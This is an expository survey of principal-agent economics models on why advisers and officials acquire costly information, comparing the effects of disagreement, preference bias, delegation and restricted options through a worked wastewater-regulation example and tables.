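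Suppose a driver faces a fine and would dislike it equally whether guilty or innocent. A more careful officer is more likely to fine her if she is guilty and less likely if she is innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally probable, these effects cancel, and an officer who sympathises with drivers has no reason to be careful. But if drivers can complain about wrongful fines and sometimes have them reversed, mistakes against drivers are partly corrected, while no driver complains about a mistake in her favour. Drivers then do better on average with careless officers, so a sympathetic officer has a reason to be careless and the principal should hire a hostile one.

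Gailmard and Patty's zealots never face this problem, because a zealot wants a particular outcome and knowing ω always helps her get closer to it when she has discretion. The third of the five premises, that the agent's interest in the outcome makes learning worth the effort, therefore holds only if better information would serve that interest. Sympathy for a tax evader is not an interest of this kind.

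A principal may also be unable to choose agents by their sympathies, because applicants know their own sympathies and the principal does not. In that case, according to the article, a job can attract both the people the principal most wants and those it least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. For example, a benefits office that needs sceptical investigators may attract sceptics who enjoy catching false claims, but also people who want claimants to have the money and take the job to investigate as little as possible.

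### Paying officials instead

In all these models, caring about policy gives agents a reason to acquire expertise, but pay might also give them one. Gailmard and Patty leave out rewards for expertise because the US civil service had introduced them only recently and made little use of them. Cameron and colleagues add that an agency's goals are often too many and too vague to measure, and that public-sector unions oppose performance pay.

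If the legislature can see the outcome, it can use pay to induce a slacker to learn. Suppose it gives her D = 1 and promises a bonus whenever y is 0. With expertise, she can earn the bonus every time by cancelling ω. Without it, she can set x = 1 and hope that ω is −1, which gives her an even chance. Expertise therefore adds half the bonus to her expected pay, and she will acquire it if the bonus exceeds 2.2, twice the cost of learning. The outcome is then always 0, which is better for the legislature than the zealot's average loss of 0.25, as long as it values the improvement at more than the extra money. Slackers in Gailmard and Patty's model therefore fail to learn both because they do not care about policy and because the legislature cannot promise such a bonus. In practice, the strictness of a wastewater rule may not be apparent until years after the official has moved on.

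Raising everyone's salary is a poor substitute for a bonus. In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers would stay if the government paid more than other employers, but they would still learn nothing. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* shows that higher wages can even reduce average effort. They make people already in the job work harder to keep it, but they also attract applicants who want only the money. The size of that second effect is uncertain. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found that career rewards in a Zambian recruitment drive for health workers attracted less public-spirited applicants overall, but the people hired performed better.

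## Advisers who disagree about the facts

In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials acquire expertise because they will later use it to set policy. An adviser lacks this incentive because the principal makes the decision. But Che and Kartik show that she may still have a strong reason to look for information if she thinks the principal is mistaken about the facts.

### The wish to persuade

Suppose an EPA official advises Congress, which sets the limit. She wants what Congress wants (b = 0) but expects the plants to be one unit dirtier than Congress does (μ = 1), and each knows what the other expects. Suppose also that the signal is public, meaning Congress sees whatever she finds.

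If the search fails, Congress sets the limit at 0. The official's best guess is 1, so she expects a loss of 2, with 1 from the distance between the two and 1 from her uncertainty. If the search succeeds, Congress sets the limit at s/2, while she would choose s/2 + 1/2. Her expected loss is then 0.75, with 1/2 from her uncertainty and 1/4 from the remaining disagreement. A signal therefore reduces her expected loss by 1.25, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser.

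Che and Kartik split this gain into two parts. Write σ₀² for the variance before a signal, σ̃² for the variance after it, and ρ for the weight that the signal gets in the new estimate, which is 1/2 in the running example. The gain from a public signal is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²).

The first bracket is the reduction in uncertainty, which is 0.5 here and which a like-minded adviser also gets. The second bracket is the gain from persuasion, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The two parties are μ apart without a signal, and a signal narrows the gap to (1 − ρ)μ, called the interim bias.

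The official expects the signal to average 1, so she expects it to move Congress from 0 to 1/2. Congress expects the signal to average 0, so it expects to stay at 0 while the official moves from 1 to 1/2. Only her expectation, right or wrong, determines how hard she searches. She searches until p = 0.625, whereas a like-minded adviser would stop at 0.25. Her extra searching raises Congress's payoff, calculated using its own beliefs, from −0.875 to −0.6875.

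Disagreement strengthens the effect of a stake but cannot replace it. With stake strength θ, the signal is worth 1.25θ to this official. Even with θ = 0.4, she would search as hard as a like-minded adviser with θ = 1. At θ = 0, she would not search at all, however wrong she thought Congress was. Training that brought her opinion into line with Congress's without changing her stake would cut her effort from 0.625 to 0.25.

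Che and Kartik open with the example of Galileo, who had to explain to people who believed the earth was stationary why a moving earth would not leave falling bodies behind. He argued that an observer shut inside a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell whether it is moving. He would have had less reason to look for such an argument if his audience had already agreed with him. Their only statistical evidence is a brief remark that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent. That fits the theory, but a difficult case could lead to both more dissents and a longer opinion.

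### Hiding evidence

Che and Kartik assume that an adviser can hide a result but cannot forge one, as with a laboratory report that Congress could check. Because searches sometimes fail, she can hide a result by claiming to have found nothing.

The effects are clearer with a smaller disagreement, μ = 0.5, because with μ = 1 the official would now search as hard as she could. Che and Kartik assume that no amount of effort makes success certain, so this example caps p at 0.9.

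She hides moderately unwelcome evidence and discloses the rest. Suppose she finds a signal of −0.5. If she discloses it, Congress will set the limit at −0.25, but she wants 0. If she keeps quiet, Congress will set a limit close to 0, so she hides the signal. Now suppose she finds a signal of −2. This convinces her that the plants are much cleaner than she had thought, so she wants a limit of −0.75. If she discloses it, Congress will set the limit at −1. She does so because silence would leave the limit close to 0, which is now too high even for her.

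Congress anticipates this, so when she reports nothing, it sets the limit slightly below 0 to allow for the chance that she is hiding a low signal. In equilibrium, where each side's expectations about the other are correct, the limit is about −0.035, and she hides signals between about −1.07 and −0.07. Che and Kartik prove that such an equilibrium exists and is unique for any given interim bias and probability of success (Proposition 1). Congress moves the limit further against the official when her interim bias is larger or when it thinks she is more likely to have found something.

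An official who really has found nothing suffers from this suspicion, since she already thought that 0 was too low. She therefore has a further reason to search. If a₀ is the limit that Congress sets after silence, the wish to avoid suspicion adds

a₀² − 2a₀μ

to the gain from a signal. The expression is positive because a₀ and μ have opposite signs. With μ = 0.5, a signal is worth 0.5 to the official for the reduction in uncertainty, 0.188 for persuasion and 0.036 for avoiding suspicion. The freedom to hide what she finds is worth another 0.009. The total is about 0.733, and her effort is 0.366, compared with 0.344 if the signal were public.

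Congress loses some evidence in exchange for this effort, since it expects the adviser to hide about a quarter of the signals she finds. If advisers' effort were fixed, Congress would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing (Proposition 2). But effort increases with the size of the disagreement (Proposition 3), and here the extra effort outweighs the lost evidence. Congress's payoff is about −0.825, compared with −0.875 from a like-minded adviser. It is also slightly higher than the −0.828 Congress would get from a public signal, though that comparison could reverse under a different assumption about how hard it is to search.

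Proposition 4 generalizes the result by showing that a principal who can choose among advisers always does better with some disagreement than with none. When the disagreement is already small, halving it cuts the gain from persuasion to a quarter. The loss from hidden evidence falls further, to about an eighth, because the adviser hides fewer signals and each one matters less. The gain therefore exceeds the loss when the disagreement is small enough. The proposition does not establish how much disagreement is best, and a large disagreement could do harm if the adviser hid a lot of evidence.

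An adviser who disagrees might demand more pay, because she works harder and expects to like the decision less. But she would also dislike the decision made without her. In the running example with μ = 1 and a public signal, she expects a payoff of about −1.61 as the adviser, after accounting for her search effort. She expects −1.69 if a like-minded adviser takes her place and −2 if Congress has no adviser. She would therefore accept without extra pay unless another job paid better. Che and Kartik prove that, with a public signal, some disagreement remains best if the principal cares more about the decision, relative to money, than advisers do, or if advisers expect whoever replaces them to be closer to the principal's opinion.

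### Why a preference bias does less

It would be easy to take this as a case for advisers who want something different from the principal. Che and Kartik's formula for an adviser who has both a difference of opinion and a preference bias shows why it is not. With a public signal, the gain is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρbμ,

which is 0.5 + 0.75μ² + bμ in the running example. If μ is zero, b drops out. An official who wants every limit 0.25 tighter than Congress does, but shares its expectations about the plants, will be 0.25 away from what she wants whether or not she finds anything.

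If she can hide the signal, a bias increases her effort but may not help Congress. An official with b = 0.25 has the same interim bias as the one with μ = 0.5, yet her effort rises only from 0.25 to 0.261, and Congress's payoff stays at −0.875 to three decimal places. She has no hope of persuading Congress, so she works harder only because she can hide evidence and fears suspicion if she reports nothing. When the bias is small, the benefit of her extra effort is also small, and the harm from what she hides roughly cancels it.

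A large bias in an adviser can benefit the principal. In a numerical example with a prior variance of 0.5, Che and Kartik found that the principal's payoff first fell as the adviser's bias grew, then rose. It exceeded the payoff from a like-minded adviser only once the bias reached about 1.4, roughly twice the standard deviation of the principal's own uncertainty.

Because of the term bμ, an adviser's preference and opinion can reinforce or undermine each other. For example, two officials might both want limits one unit tighter than Congress does, but one expects the plants to be dirtier than Congress thinks (μ = 0.5) and the other expects them to be cleaner (μ = −0.5). The first gains 1.1875 from a public signal and searches until p = 0.594. The second gains only 0.1875 and stops at p = 0.094, well short of a like-minded adviser, because she expects the samples to weaken the case for the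 limit she wants. If her bias were larger than about 1.4, she would prefer that Congress see no samples.

Corollaries 1 and 2 extend this pattern to signals that the adviser can hide. Raising either the bias or the difference of opinion increases effort when both point the same way. An adviser who is confident that the facts support her preference also works harder than one who doubts it equally strongly. A principal who knows only that an adviser wants tight limits therefore cannot tell whether the adviser will work hard.

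### Setting an opinion against a preference

Corollary 3 gives a way to get both effort and honesty. Suppose the official expects the plants to be one unit dirtier than Congress does but wants limits half a unit looser (μ = 1, b = −0.5). After any signal, her estimate is 0.5 above Congress's, but her preference for looser limits cancels the difference. She wants exactly the limit that Congress will set, so she discloses everything. Before the signal, however, she wants a limit of 0.5 where Congress would set 0, and she expects the samples to close that gap. A signal is therefore worth 0.75 to her, and she searches 1.5 times as hard as a like-minded adviser.

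The table compares her with the other advisers, all of whom can hide what they find.

| Adviser | Interim bias | Probability of a signal | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.261 | −0.875 |
| μ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.366 | −0.825 |
| μ = 0.5, b = −0.25 | 0 | 0.281 | −0.859 |
| μ = 1, b = −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.813 |

The offsetting preference also removes part of the official's reason to persuade. Adding it to the official with μ = 0.5 makes her honest but lowers Congress's payoff from −0.825 to −0.859. To beat −0.825 with an adviser who hides nothing, Congress would need one who disagreed by at least 0.9 and had the matching bias. Che and Kartik note that a principal with an unlimited choice of advisers could keep raising the disagreement and the offsetting bias together. They think the choice is probably limited in practice, in which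 case the best adviser may be one who hides something.

Congress can only choose among the people who apply, but a developer that trains an AI system might have some control over both its beliefs and its preferences. Even so, the offset would be hard to use, because the right bias, −(1 − ρ)μ, depends on how good the evidence will be. If the adviser with μ = 1 and b = −0.5 obtained nine signals when the principal had planned for one, her opinion would raise her estimate by only 0.1. She would then want limits 0.4 looser than the principal did, and would have a reason to hide evidence of dirty plants. The same thing would happen gradually over a series of decisions about one industry, as experience corrected her opinion but did not change her preference.

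The principal would also be teaching the agent something the principal believes is false. An agent that discovered this would have good reason to drop the opinion. Che and Kartik's adviser keeps her view even though she knows the principal disagrees, but she did not get that view from the principal.

A principal could instead pretend to hold a different opinion and leave the adviser's beliefs alone. Che and Kartik suggest that this is why people play devil's advocate, and note that it works only if the listener does not know the speaker's real view. In the running example, a like-minded official who wrongly thought that Congress's best guess was one unit below hers would search exactly as hard as an official with μ = 1, and would hide evidence for the same reasons.

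### Can people simply disagree?

Game theorists usually assume that people start from a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. An official who learned that Congress expected cleaner plants than she did would then suspect that Congress knew something she didn't, and would revise her estimate. A known disagreement could not last, so the persuasion motive would disappear.

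Che and Kartik reply that open disagreement is common, for example about how serious global warming is, and that people may interpret the same public information differently. Employees who all want their firm to invest in the better of two technologies may still disagree about which is better. This seems a reasonable description of officials who have had long and different careers. It is less convincing for an adviser who knows she has no grounds for her opinion.

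In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when two people have different priors, each roughly expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own prior. Their theorem extends the persuasion motive beyond normal distributions, but it still requires the priors to differ.

Xu and Suen's *Investment in Concealable Information* (2012) shows that, even when an adviser and a decision maker have the same prior, being able to hide results can give the adviser a reason to investigate. The adviser wants the decision maker to take as high an action as possible, whatever the truth is. The state is either 0 or 1, and her action equals the probability she assigns to 1. Suppose both start at 0.5, and evidence will move her to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. If the adviser must disclose whatever he finds, he expects an average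 action of 0.5, which he already has, so he does not investigate. If he can hide the bad result at no cost, and she stays at 0.5 when he reports nothing, he expects an average of 0.65, so he has a reason to investigate.

A suspicious decision maker would assign a probability below 0.5 after silence, but Xu and Suen show that the adviser still investigates as long as hiding evidence is not too hard. Making it harder reduces his effort. It can even lead him to hide evidence more often, because a decision maker who thinks the adviser probably found nothing is less suspicious of his silence. Xu and Suen cite a similar argument that forcing pharmaceutical companies to publish all trial results may deter them from running the trials.

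Xu and Suen's adviser cares strongly about the decision but not at all about whether it is right. The official in the running example, by contrast, has a target that depends on the facts, so she gains 0.5 from a reduction in uncertainty whatever her bias. The adviser's interest in the outcome, like an official's sympathy for a tax evader, does not by itself give him a reason to learn. If he had to disclose everything, removing his stake would therefore not reduce his effort.

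In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) found that each expert searches less when others search more, so a principal may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others have opposite biases.

### Evidence of uncertain quality

In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser either finds a signal of fixed quality or finds nothing. More often, effort improves the evidence by degrees, as when the EPA samples 12 plants instead of 7. Che and Kartik argue that persuasion would work in much the same way in such cases, because better evidence moves the principal further, and an adviser who thinks the principal is wrong has more to gain from that.

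Che and Kartik make a similar argument about advisers who can distort a result at some loss to themselves. If precise results are harder to distort, a suspicious principal will discount imprecise ones most heavily, so an adviser who disagrees has another reason to make her evidence precise. They sketch both extensions but don't prove a full set of results for them.

A more serious difficulty is that principals may discount surprising evidence. Congress might ignore results that conflict with what it already believes, or it might conclude from a startling result that the official is incompetent. An official who disagrees strongly with Congress expects to find such results, so she expects Congress to ignore her and has less reason to search. Che and Kartik accept this. In their basic model with public signals, the best adviser is the most extreme one available, but they conclude that a principal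 who discounts surprising evidence should avoid extreme advisers. Some disagreement is still better than none if the principal does not discount too heavily. They predict smaller differences of opinion between principals and advisers whose competence is not yet established.

In another recent model, a gap in beliefs only does harm. In Shen (2025), *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, a principal with some private information consults several agents and then hires one to carry out what that agent recommended. The agents want to be hired and do not care whether the decision is right. If they think the principal is overconfident in her own information, they may recommend what they guess she believes. In some cases the principal then cannot reach an efficient decision however easy the information is to acquire, although consulting enough agents solves the problem. Disagreement encourages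 honest work only in agents with a stake in the decision, and these agents gain nothing from a better one.

### Yes-or-no decisions

A wastewater limit can take any value, but many decisions have only two options, and a different kind of adviser may work hardest on those. Dur and Swank (2005), in *Producing and manipulating information*, found that an adviser with no bias toward either option works hardest.

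A simplified version shows why. Suppose a project is equally likely to bring a benefit of +1 or −1, and each person adds a constant, called their leaning, that reflects their values. An adviser with a leaning of 0 gains nothing on average from approving the project blindly. If she knew the benefit, she would approve only when it was +1 and gain 0.5 on average, so the information is worth 0.5 to her. An adviser with a leaning of 0.5 expects 0.5 from blind approval and 0.75 from an informed choice, so the information is worth only 0.25. At a leaning of 1 the information is worth nothing, because she would not prefer to reject the project even if she knew the benefit was −1.

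The unbiased adviser, whose leaning is 0, cares about the project as much as anyone, and she works hardest because which option she prefers depends on the facts. The result therefore supports having advisers with open minds, but not removing their stake.

In the 2003 working version, which has the same title, Dur and Swank first assume that the policy maker cannot verify what the adviser reports. A policy maker with a leaning then faces a trade-off, because an adviser with the same leaning reports honestly but an open-minded one works harder. The best adviser has a leaning somewhere between the two. Only a policy maker with no leaning should choose an adviser exactly like himself.

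When the policy maker can verify the evidence, the best adviser is one who leans strongly the other way. Suppose he has a leaning of 0.5 and will approve the project unless someone shows him the benefit is −1. An adviser with a leaning of −0.5 expects to lose 0.5 if he approves it without evidence and to gain 0.25 if he knows the truth, so the evidence is worth 0.75 to her. That is three times what it is worth to an adviser who shares his leaning. This is close to Che and Kartik's result, but here the opposition can come from values as well as from beliefs about the facts.

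Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Costly Expertise*, also study public evidence about a two-way choice, whether to continue a project that may be great or inferior. Their experts differ in how much they mind the two possible mistakes, abandoning a great project and continuing an inferior one. If both kinds of project are equally likely and the principal hires one expert, any expert would acquire the same accuracy, because those who mind one mistake more mind the other less. If 70% of projects are great, the principal does best to hire an expert who minds only abandoning a great project, since she is more likely to suffer that mistake. If the principal consults two experts in turn, the best pair are both extreme and both opposed to the principal's inclination, provided the principal's view is not too extreme to be changed.

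Che and Kartik attribute the contrast with their own result to the number of options. When there are only two and the principal is about to choose the one the adviser likes less, evidence can only help the adviser. When the decision can take any value, evidence may also make the outcome worse for her. In its study of tobacco processors, the EPA asked whether their toxic discharges were trivial, which is close to a yes-or-no question. The default was no regulation, so an official who wanted regulation could only gain by searching. If the question were instead how strict a limit should be, the samples might lead Congress to loosen it, and her preference alone would no longer give her a reason to look.

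## When the expert also makes the decision

An adviser who disagrees with Congress searches hard because she has to change Congress's mind. But Congress often leaves the decision to the expert, as it does when the EPA sets wastewater limits. An official who decides for herself still wants to know the facts, but she no longer needs to convince anyone. Whether she searches more or less than the adviser depends largely on what happens when her search finds nothing.

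### Control as a reason to learn

The best-known argument that authority encourages learning comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997). As Che and Kartik summarise it, a principal who delegates loses control, because the agent will sometimes choose what the principal would not. In return, the agent shows more initiative, because no one can overrule her when she acts on what she has learned. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both parties prefer to undertake no project if neither learns anything, so authority matters only once someone has information.

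Suppose a similar rule in the running example keeps the limit at 0 unless the search succeeds, whoever has authority, and that Congress sees whatever the official finds. The official who expects the plants to be one unit dirtier than Congress does (μ = 1) gains 1.25 from a signal when she is an adviser. If she sets the limit herself after a signal, her expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.75 as an adviser. Authority therefore raises the value of a signal to 1.5 and her effort from 0.625 to 0.75.

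Congress gives up control to get this extra effort. Every limit she sets after a signal is 0.5 too high by Congress's estimate. Congress's payoff is −0.8125, which is better than the −1 it would get without her but worse than the −0.6875 it would get by keeping her as an adviser.

Under the same rule, a preference bias also increases effort. An official who shares Congress's expectations but wants every limit 0.5 higher can get her way only if she finds a signal. A signal is then worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5, so she searches until p = 0.375 instead of 0.25. Discretion gives her a reason to learn, much as it does for Gailmard and Patty's zealots. Congress's payoff is about −0.906, lower than the −0.875 it would get if she only advised.

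### No one left to persuade

Che and Kartik drop the assumption that the parties agree when they have no information. An official who can set any limit she likes does not have to wait for evidence before acting on her opinion. With μ = 1, she sets the limit at 1 if her search fails and at s/2 + 1/2 if it succeeds. Her expected loss is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a signal is worth 0.5 to her and her effort returns to 0.25, the same as a like-minded agent's. Congress, using its own beliefs, expects a loss of 2 if she finds nothing and 0.75 if she finds a signal. Its payoff is therefore

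0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−0.75) = −1.6875.

| Who sets the limit after a signal | What happens without a signal | Official's effort | Congress's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Congress sets 0 | 0.625 | −0.6875 |
| Official | Limit stays at 0 | 0.75 | −0.8125 |
| Official | Official sets 1 | 0.25 | −1.6875 |

Che and Kartik separate two effects of delegation on her effort. Control over how to use a signal makes it worth 0.25 more to her, which is Aghion and Tirole's initiative effect. But her expected loss when she finds nothing also falls, from 2 to 1, because she no longer has to accept a limit that she thinks is too low. Che and Kartik call this complacency. Together the two effects lower the value of a signal by 0.75, the same amount that the wish to persuade had added.

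The benefit of disagreement among advisers therefore doesn't justify delegating to someone who disagrees. Under full delegation Congress's payoff is −0.875 − 0.8125μ², so any difference of opinion hurts it. When μ exceeds about 0.39, Congress does better setting the limit itself without an expert.

Che and Kartik prove a more general result, Proposition 6, for the case where the principal can also search and both parties see whatever either finds. Delegation then reduces the agent's effort and increases the principal's, and the principal always prefers to keep authority. For example, suppose μ = 1 and Congress can search at the same cost as the official. If Congress decides, the official searches until p is about 0.56, and Congress searches until its own probability of success is about 0.11. If the official decides, these figures are reversed, because Congress now has to persuade her. The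 chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.6 either way, but Congress's payoff, including its search costs, falls from −0.71 to −1.55. A Congress that relies on experts because it cannot do fieldwork would lose the official's effort and be unable to replace it with its own.

If the official has only a preference bias, initiative and complacency cancel exactly, as Che and Kartik point out in Remark 2, so she exerts the same effort whoever decides. Congress still prefers to keep authority, because she would set limits too high by b.

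The comparison is harder when the official can hide what she finds. If Congress delegates, she no longer has to fear that it will be suspicious when she reports nothing, so she has one less reason to search. But if Congress keeps authority, she may withhold some of her evidence, and Che and Kartik do not establish which arrangement is better for every difference of opinion. They cite Dessein (2002), who found that a principal should delegate to an expert who already has the information but cannot prove it, provided their conflict of interest is small enough.

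The answer is clearer if Congress can also choose the agent. According to Proposition 7, if Congress delegates, it should choose a like-minded agent, but it does better still by keeping authority and choosing an adviser with a sufficiently small difference of opinion.

So Aghion and Tirole differ from Che and Kartik mainly over what an uninformed agent may do. An official who needs samples to support a limit is closer to Aghion and Tirole's model, while one who can issue a limit on her best judgment is closer to Che and Kartik's. A principal who delegates might therefore preserve much of the agent's incentive to learn by requiring evidence for any departure from a default.

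A principal can also delegate to a biased expert but keep the right to stop the expert's research and make the decision herself. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2023) found that this right helps the principal when her preferences and the expert's are far enough apart, but can hurt her when they are close.

### An agent who is less certain

In the running example, μ changes the official's best guess but not how sure she is of it. Her variance is 1, like Congress's, so with full authority she has exactly as much to learn as a like-minded agent. But Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) found in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that a principal can benefit from delegating to an agent who is less certain than the principal.

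Their simplest example has only two options. Suppose these are to regulate an industry or leave it unregulated, and Congress is 90% sure that the industry's discharges are trivial. Congress and the agent each get 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can discover the truth, but doing so subtracts 0.3 from its own payoff and nothing from Congress's.

An agent who is also 90% sure expects to be right nine times in ten without learning anything. Learning would raise her expected payoff by only 0.1, so she stays uninformed and leaves the industry alone. An agent who thinks the odds are even expects to be right half the time, so learning is worth 0.5 to her. She learns the truth, and Congress gets the right decision for certain. Any agent whose belief is between 30% and 70% would also learn the truth.

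The same thing happens in the running example if the official is less certain. Suppose her best guess is 0, like Congress's, but her variance is 2 instead of 1. A signal now reduces her variance from 2 to 2/3, so she searches until p is about 0.67. Congress thinks she gives the signal too much weight, because she sets the limit at two thirds of the signal instead of half. Congress's payoff still rises from −0.875 to about −0.704, nearly as high as with the adviser who had μ = 1.

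This agent works hard for much the same reason as Dur and Swank's open-minded adviser, who does not know which option she will prefer until she sees the facts. The agent must still care about getting the decision right. If her stake were θ, learning would be worth 0.5θ to her in the two-option example, so at θ = 0 she would guess.

Ilinov and colleagues assume that the principal knows each agent's initial belief, perhaps from the agent's reputation. But applicants who knew that Congress wanted doubters could pretend to have doubts, a problem the researchers leave for later work.

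### Choosing what to study

So far the agent has learned either everything or nothing. In Ilinov and colleagues' main model, she can also choose which kind of mistake to guard against. An official who is almost sure the discharges are trivial will take more care to avoid regulating a harmless industry than to detect a harmful one, because she thinks a harmful one is unlikely.

In this model, the cost of an investigation is proportional to how much the agent expects it to reduce her uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when the odds are even. The following table shows what three agents would do if, as before, the cost of going from even odds to complete certainty were 0.3.

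| Agent's belief that the discharges are trivial | Chance of a right decision if they are trivial | Chance of a right decision if they are harmful | Congress's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.108 | 0.910 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 0.709 | 0.950 |
| 50% | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 |

Without an agent, Congress would leave the industry alone and expect a payoff of 0.9. An agent who shares Congress's belief barely improves on that, because she misses most of the harmful cases. An agent who thinks the industry is equally likely to be harmful or harmless learns the most, but she regulates 9% of harmless industries, and Congress thinks nearly all industries are harmless. The agent who is 75% sure the industry is harmless gives Congress the highest payoff. One who was only 30% sure would give Congress about 0.80, which is worse than having no agent.

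Proposition 2 gives the best agent's belief. If the principal assigns a probability m to the likelier state, the agent should assign it

√m / (√m + √(1 − m)).

The agent's odds should be the square root of the principal's. When Congress's odds are 9 to 1, the agent's should be 3 to 1, or 75%. The same rule applies with more than two options. If Congress thought three options had chances of being right in the ratio 9:4:1, the best agent would put them at 3:2:1. She would seriously consider at least as many options as an agent who shared Congress's view.

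The best belief is the same whatever the price of information, although a high enough price stops even the best agent from learning. That belief depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. Some economists have criticised this measure because it makes the cost of the same investigation depend on what the investigator already believes. Ilinov and colleagues accept that another measure would change the exact trade-off, but expect the main result to hold.

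In this model, a preference can have the same effect as a belief. An agent who shared Congress's 90% confidence but had a suitable preference for regulation would make the same decisions as the agent who is 75% sure. This differs from the running example, where b had no effect on the effort of an agent with full authority. Here, with two options, a preference for the one less likely to be right can leave her nearly indifferent between them, and the facts then matter more to her choice.

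Authority also matters less when a decision can only be right or wrong. According to Proposition 10, Congress could keep the decision and get the same result as it would by delegating if it followed the agent's recommendations. If the agent who is 75% sure recommended regulation, Congress would put the chance that the discharges were harmful at about 77%, so it would follow her advice. However, she might learn nothing because she expects Congress to ignore her, in which case Congress is right to ignore her. With a numerical limit, Congress would want to adjust almost every recommendation, so advice would no longer match delegation.

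Ilinov and colleagues also question how far Che and Kartik's result extends. They suspect, but do not prove, that an adviser who could choose what to study would look for the evidence most likely to persuade rather than for more evidence. If they are right, greater effort by an adviser who disagrees with the principal may help the principal less than it appears to.

### Banning the safe choice

A principal who delegates can also limit the agent's options. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, showed that this can be worthwhile even if the two agree about what to do once the facts are known. The principal removes the intermediate options, which are best when the agent knows little, so that the agent has more to lose by staying uninformed.

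Suppose Congress forbids a like-minded official from setting any limit between −0.4 and 0.4. If her search fails, she wants 0 but the closest she can choose is −0.4 or 0.4, which adds 0.16 to her expected loss. If it succeeds, she wants a forbidden limit only about 43% of the time, and the nearest permitted one is then often close to what she wants. The ban therefore adds only about 0.024 to her expected loss after a signal. This raises the value of a signal to her from 0.5 to about 0.636.

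The ban hurts Congress whenever the search fails, so it pays only if failure is rare or effort responds strongly.

| Cost of search | Effort without the ban | Effort with the ban | Congress's payoff without the ban | Congress's payoff with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.25 | 0.318 | −0.875 | −0.958 |
| 0.4p² | 0.625 | 0.795 | −0.6875 | −0.654 |

Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, report a condition from Szalay's work under which the best set of options for an unbiased agent has a gap around the safe choice. Write p₀ for the agent's effort without restrictions, c′ for the marginal cost of effort and c″ for the rate at which that marginal cost rises. The condition is

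c′(p₀)/c″(p₀) > 1 − p₀.

The right-hand side is the chance that the search fails and Congress suffers from the ban. The left-hand side measures how much Congress gains from the extra effort. When the cost is proportional to p², the left-hand side is p₀, so the search must already succeed more than half the time. It does so in the second row of the table but not in the first.

Congress must also be able to commit to the ban. When a like-minded official finds nothing, both she and Congress would prefer a limit of 0. If she expects Congress to allow that limit after all, the ban no longer gives her a reason to search.

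The method does not work for every kind of decision. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, forbidding an option never helps the principal. The safe choice is the option most likely to be right, so banning it would prevent the agent from choosing it even when she had learned that it was right. A wastewater limit close to the best one may do almost as well, but when options are simply right or wrong, no wrong option is almost as good as the right one.

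### When a small bias helps

If the official shares Congress's preferences, the ban hurts Congress as much as it hurts her. Ball and Gao found that a small preference bias can reduce the harm the punishment does to the principal.

Suppose search costs 0.4p² and the official wants every limit 0.08 higher than Congress does. Without a signal, her favourite limit is 0.08, so Congress moves the ban up by 0.08, forbidding anything between −0.32 and 0.48. If she finds nothing, she is equally happy with either end of the gap. Ball and Gao assume that an indifferent agent takes the option the principal prefers. Here that is −0.32, which is closer to Congress's best guess than the −0.4 an unbiased official would choose. After a signal, her limits are 0.08 higher than an unbiased official's would be under the original ban, but this lowers Congress's payoff only slightly. Overall, its payoff rises from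 about −0.654 to −0.647. With a bias of 0.2, it would fall to −0.661.

Her effort is 0.795 in all three cases, because moving the ban with her bias leaves the value of a signal unchanged. Ball and Gao use the same technique to prove that a small bias can help. In their model, bias reduces what the principal loses by motivating the agent, without making her more curious. If Congress instead gave her a range of permitted limits with no gap, a smaller bias would increase her gain from learning, and Congress would always prefer less bias.

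Theorem 3 establishes the benefit when losses are squared, the state is symmetrically distributed and the bias is the same in every state, provided that the condition reported from Szalay holds. The helpful bias is small. In Ball and Gao's main example, where the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best bias for the principal never exceeds about 0.045. A principal facing an expert who already knew the state would delegate at any bias below 0.5, so an agent could be too closely aligned with the principal only in about the bottom 9% of that range. If learning is burdensome enough, the best bias in the example is zero.

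For larger biases, the principal mainly needs to restrain the agent, and the best set of options may be a range that stops below the limit the agent would choose without information. Ball and Gao also found that when learning is very costly, the principal should sometimes permit one option so high that both parties consider it excessive in every state. Permitting it gives the agent another reason to learn the state, because she would use it only after learning that the state was very high, when her other options were much too low.

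The effect of such a ban also depends on the agent's stake. If θ is the strength of the official's stake, the ban adds 0.16θ to her loss after a failed search, so it does not affect an official who does not care which limit she sets.

The table below compares each agent's effort with that of a like-minded agent who has the same cost of learning and decides freely. Every agent in the table cares about the outcome and would stop searching if θ were zero.

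| Who decides | What differs from the principal | How learning works | Effort compared with a like-minded agent who decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, who sees the evidence (Che and Kartik) | Best guess about the facts | Search succeeds or fails | Higher |
| Principal, who sees the evidence (Che and Kartik) | Preference | Search succeeds or fails | Same |
| Agent (Che and Kartik) | Best guess or preference | Search succeeds or fails | Same |
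| Agent, but a default applies without evidence (running example, after Aghion and Tirole) | Best guess or preference | Search succeeds or fails | Higher |
| Agent (Ilinov and colleagues) | Less certain | Agent learns everything or nothing | Higher if the cost is low enough for her to learn but too high for a like-minded agent |
| Agent, or a principal who follows her advice (Ilinov and colleagues) | Somewhat less certain | Agent chooses what to study | Higher unless learning costs too much, with more attention to the less likely state |
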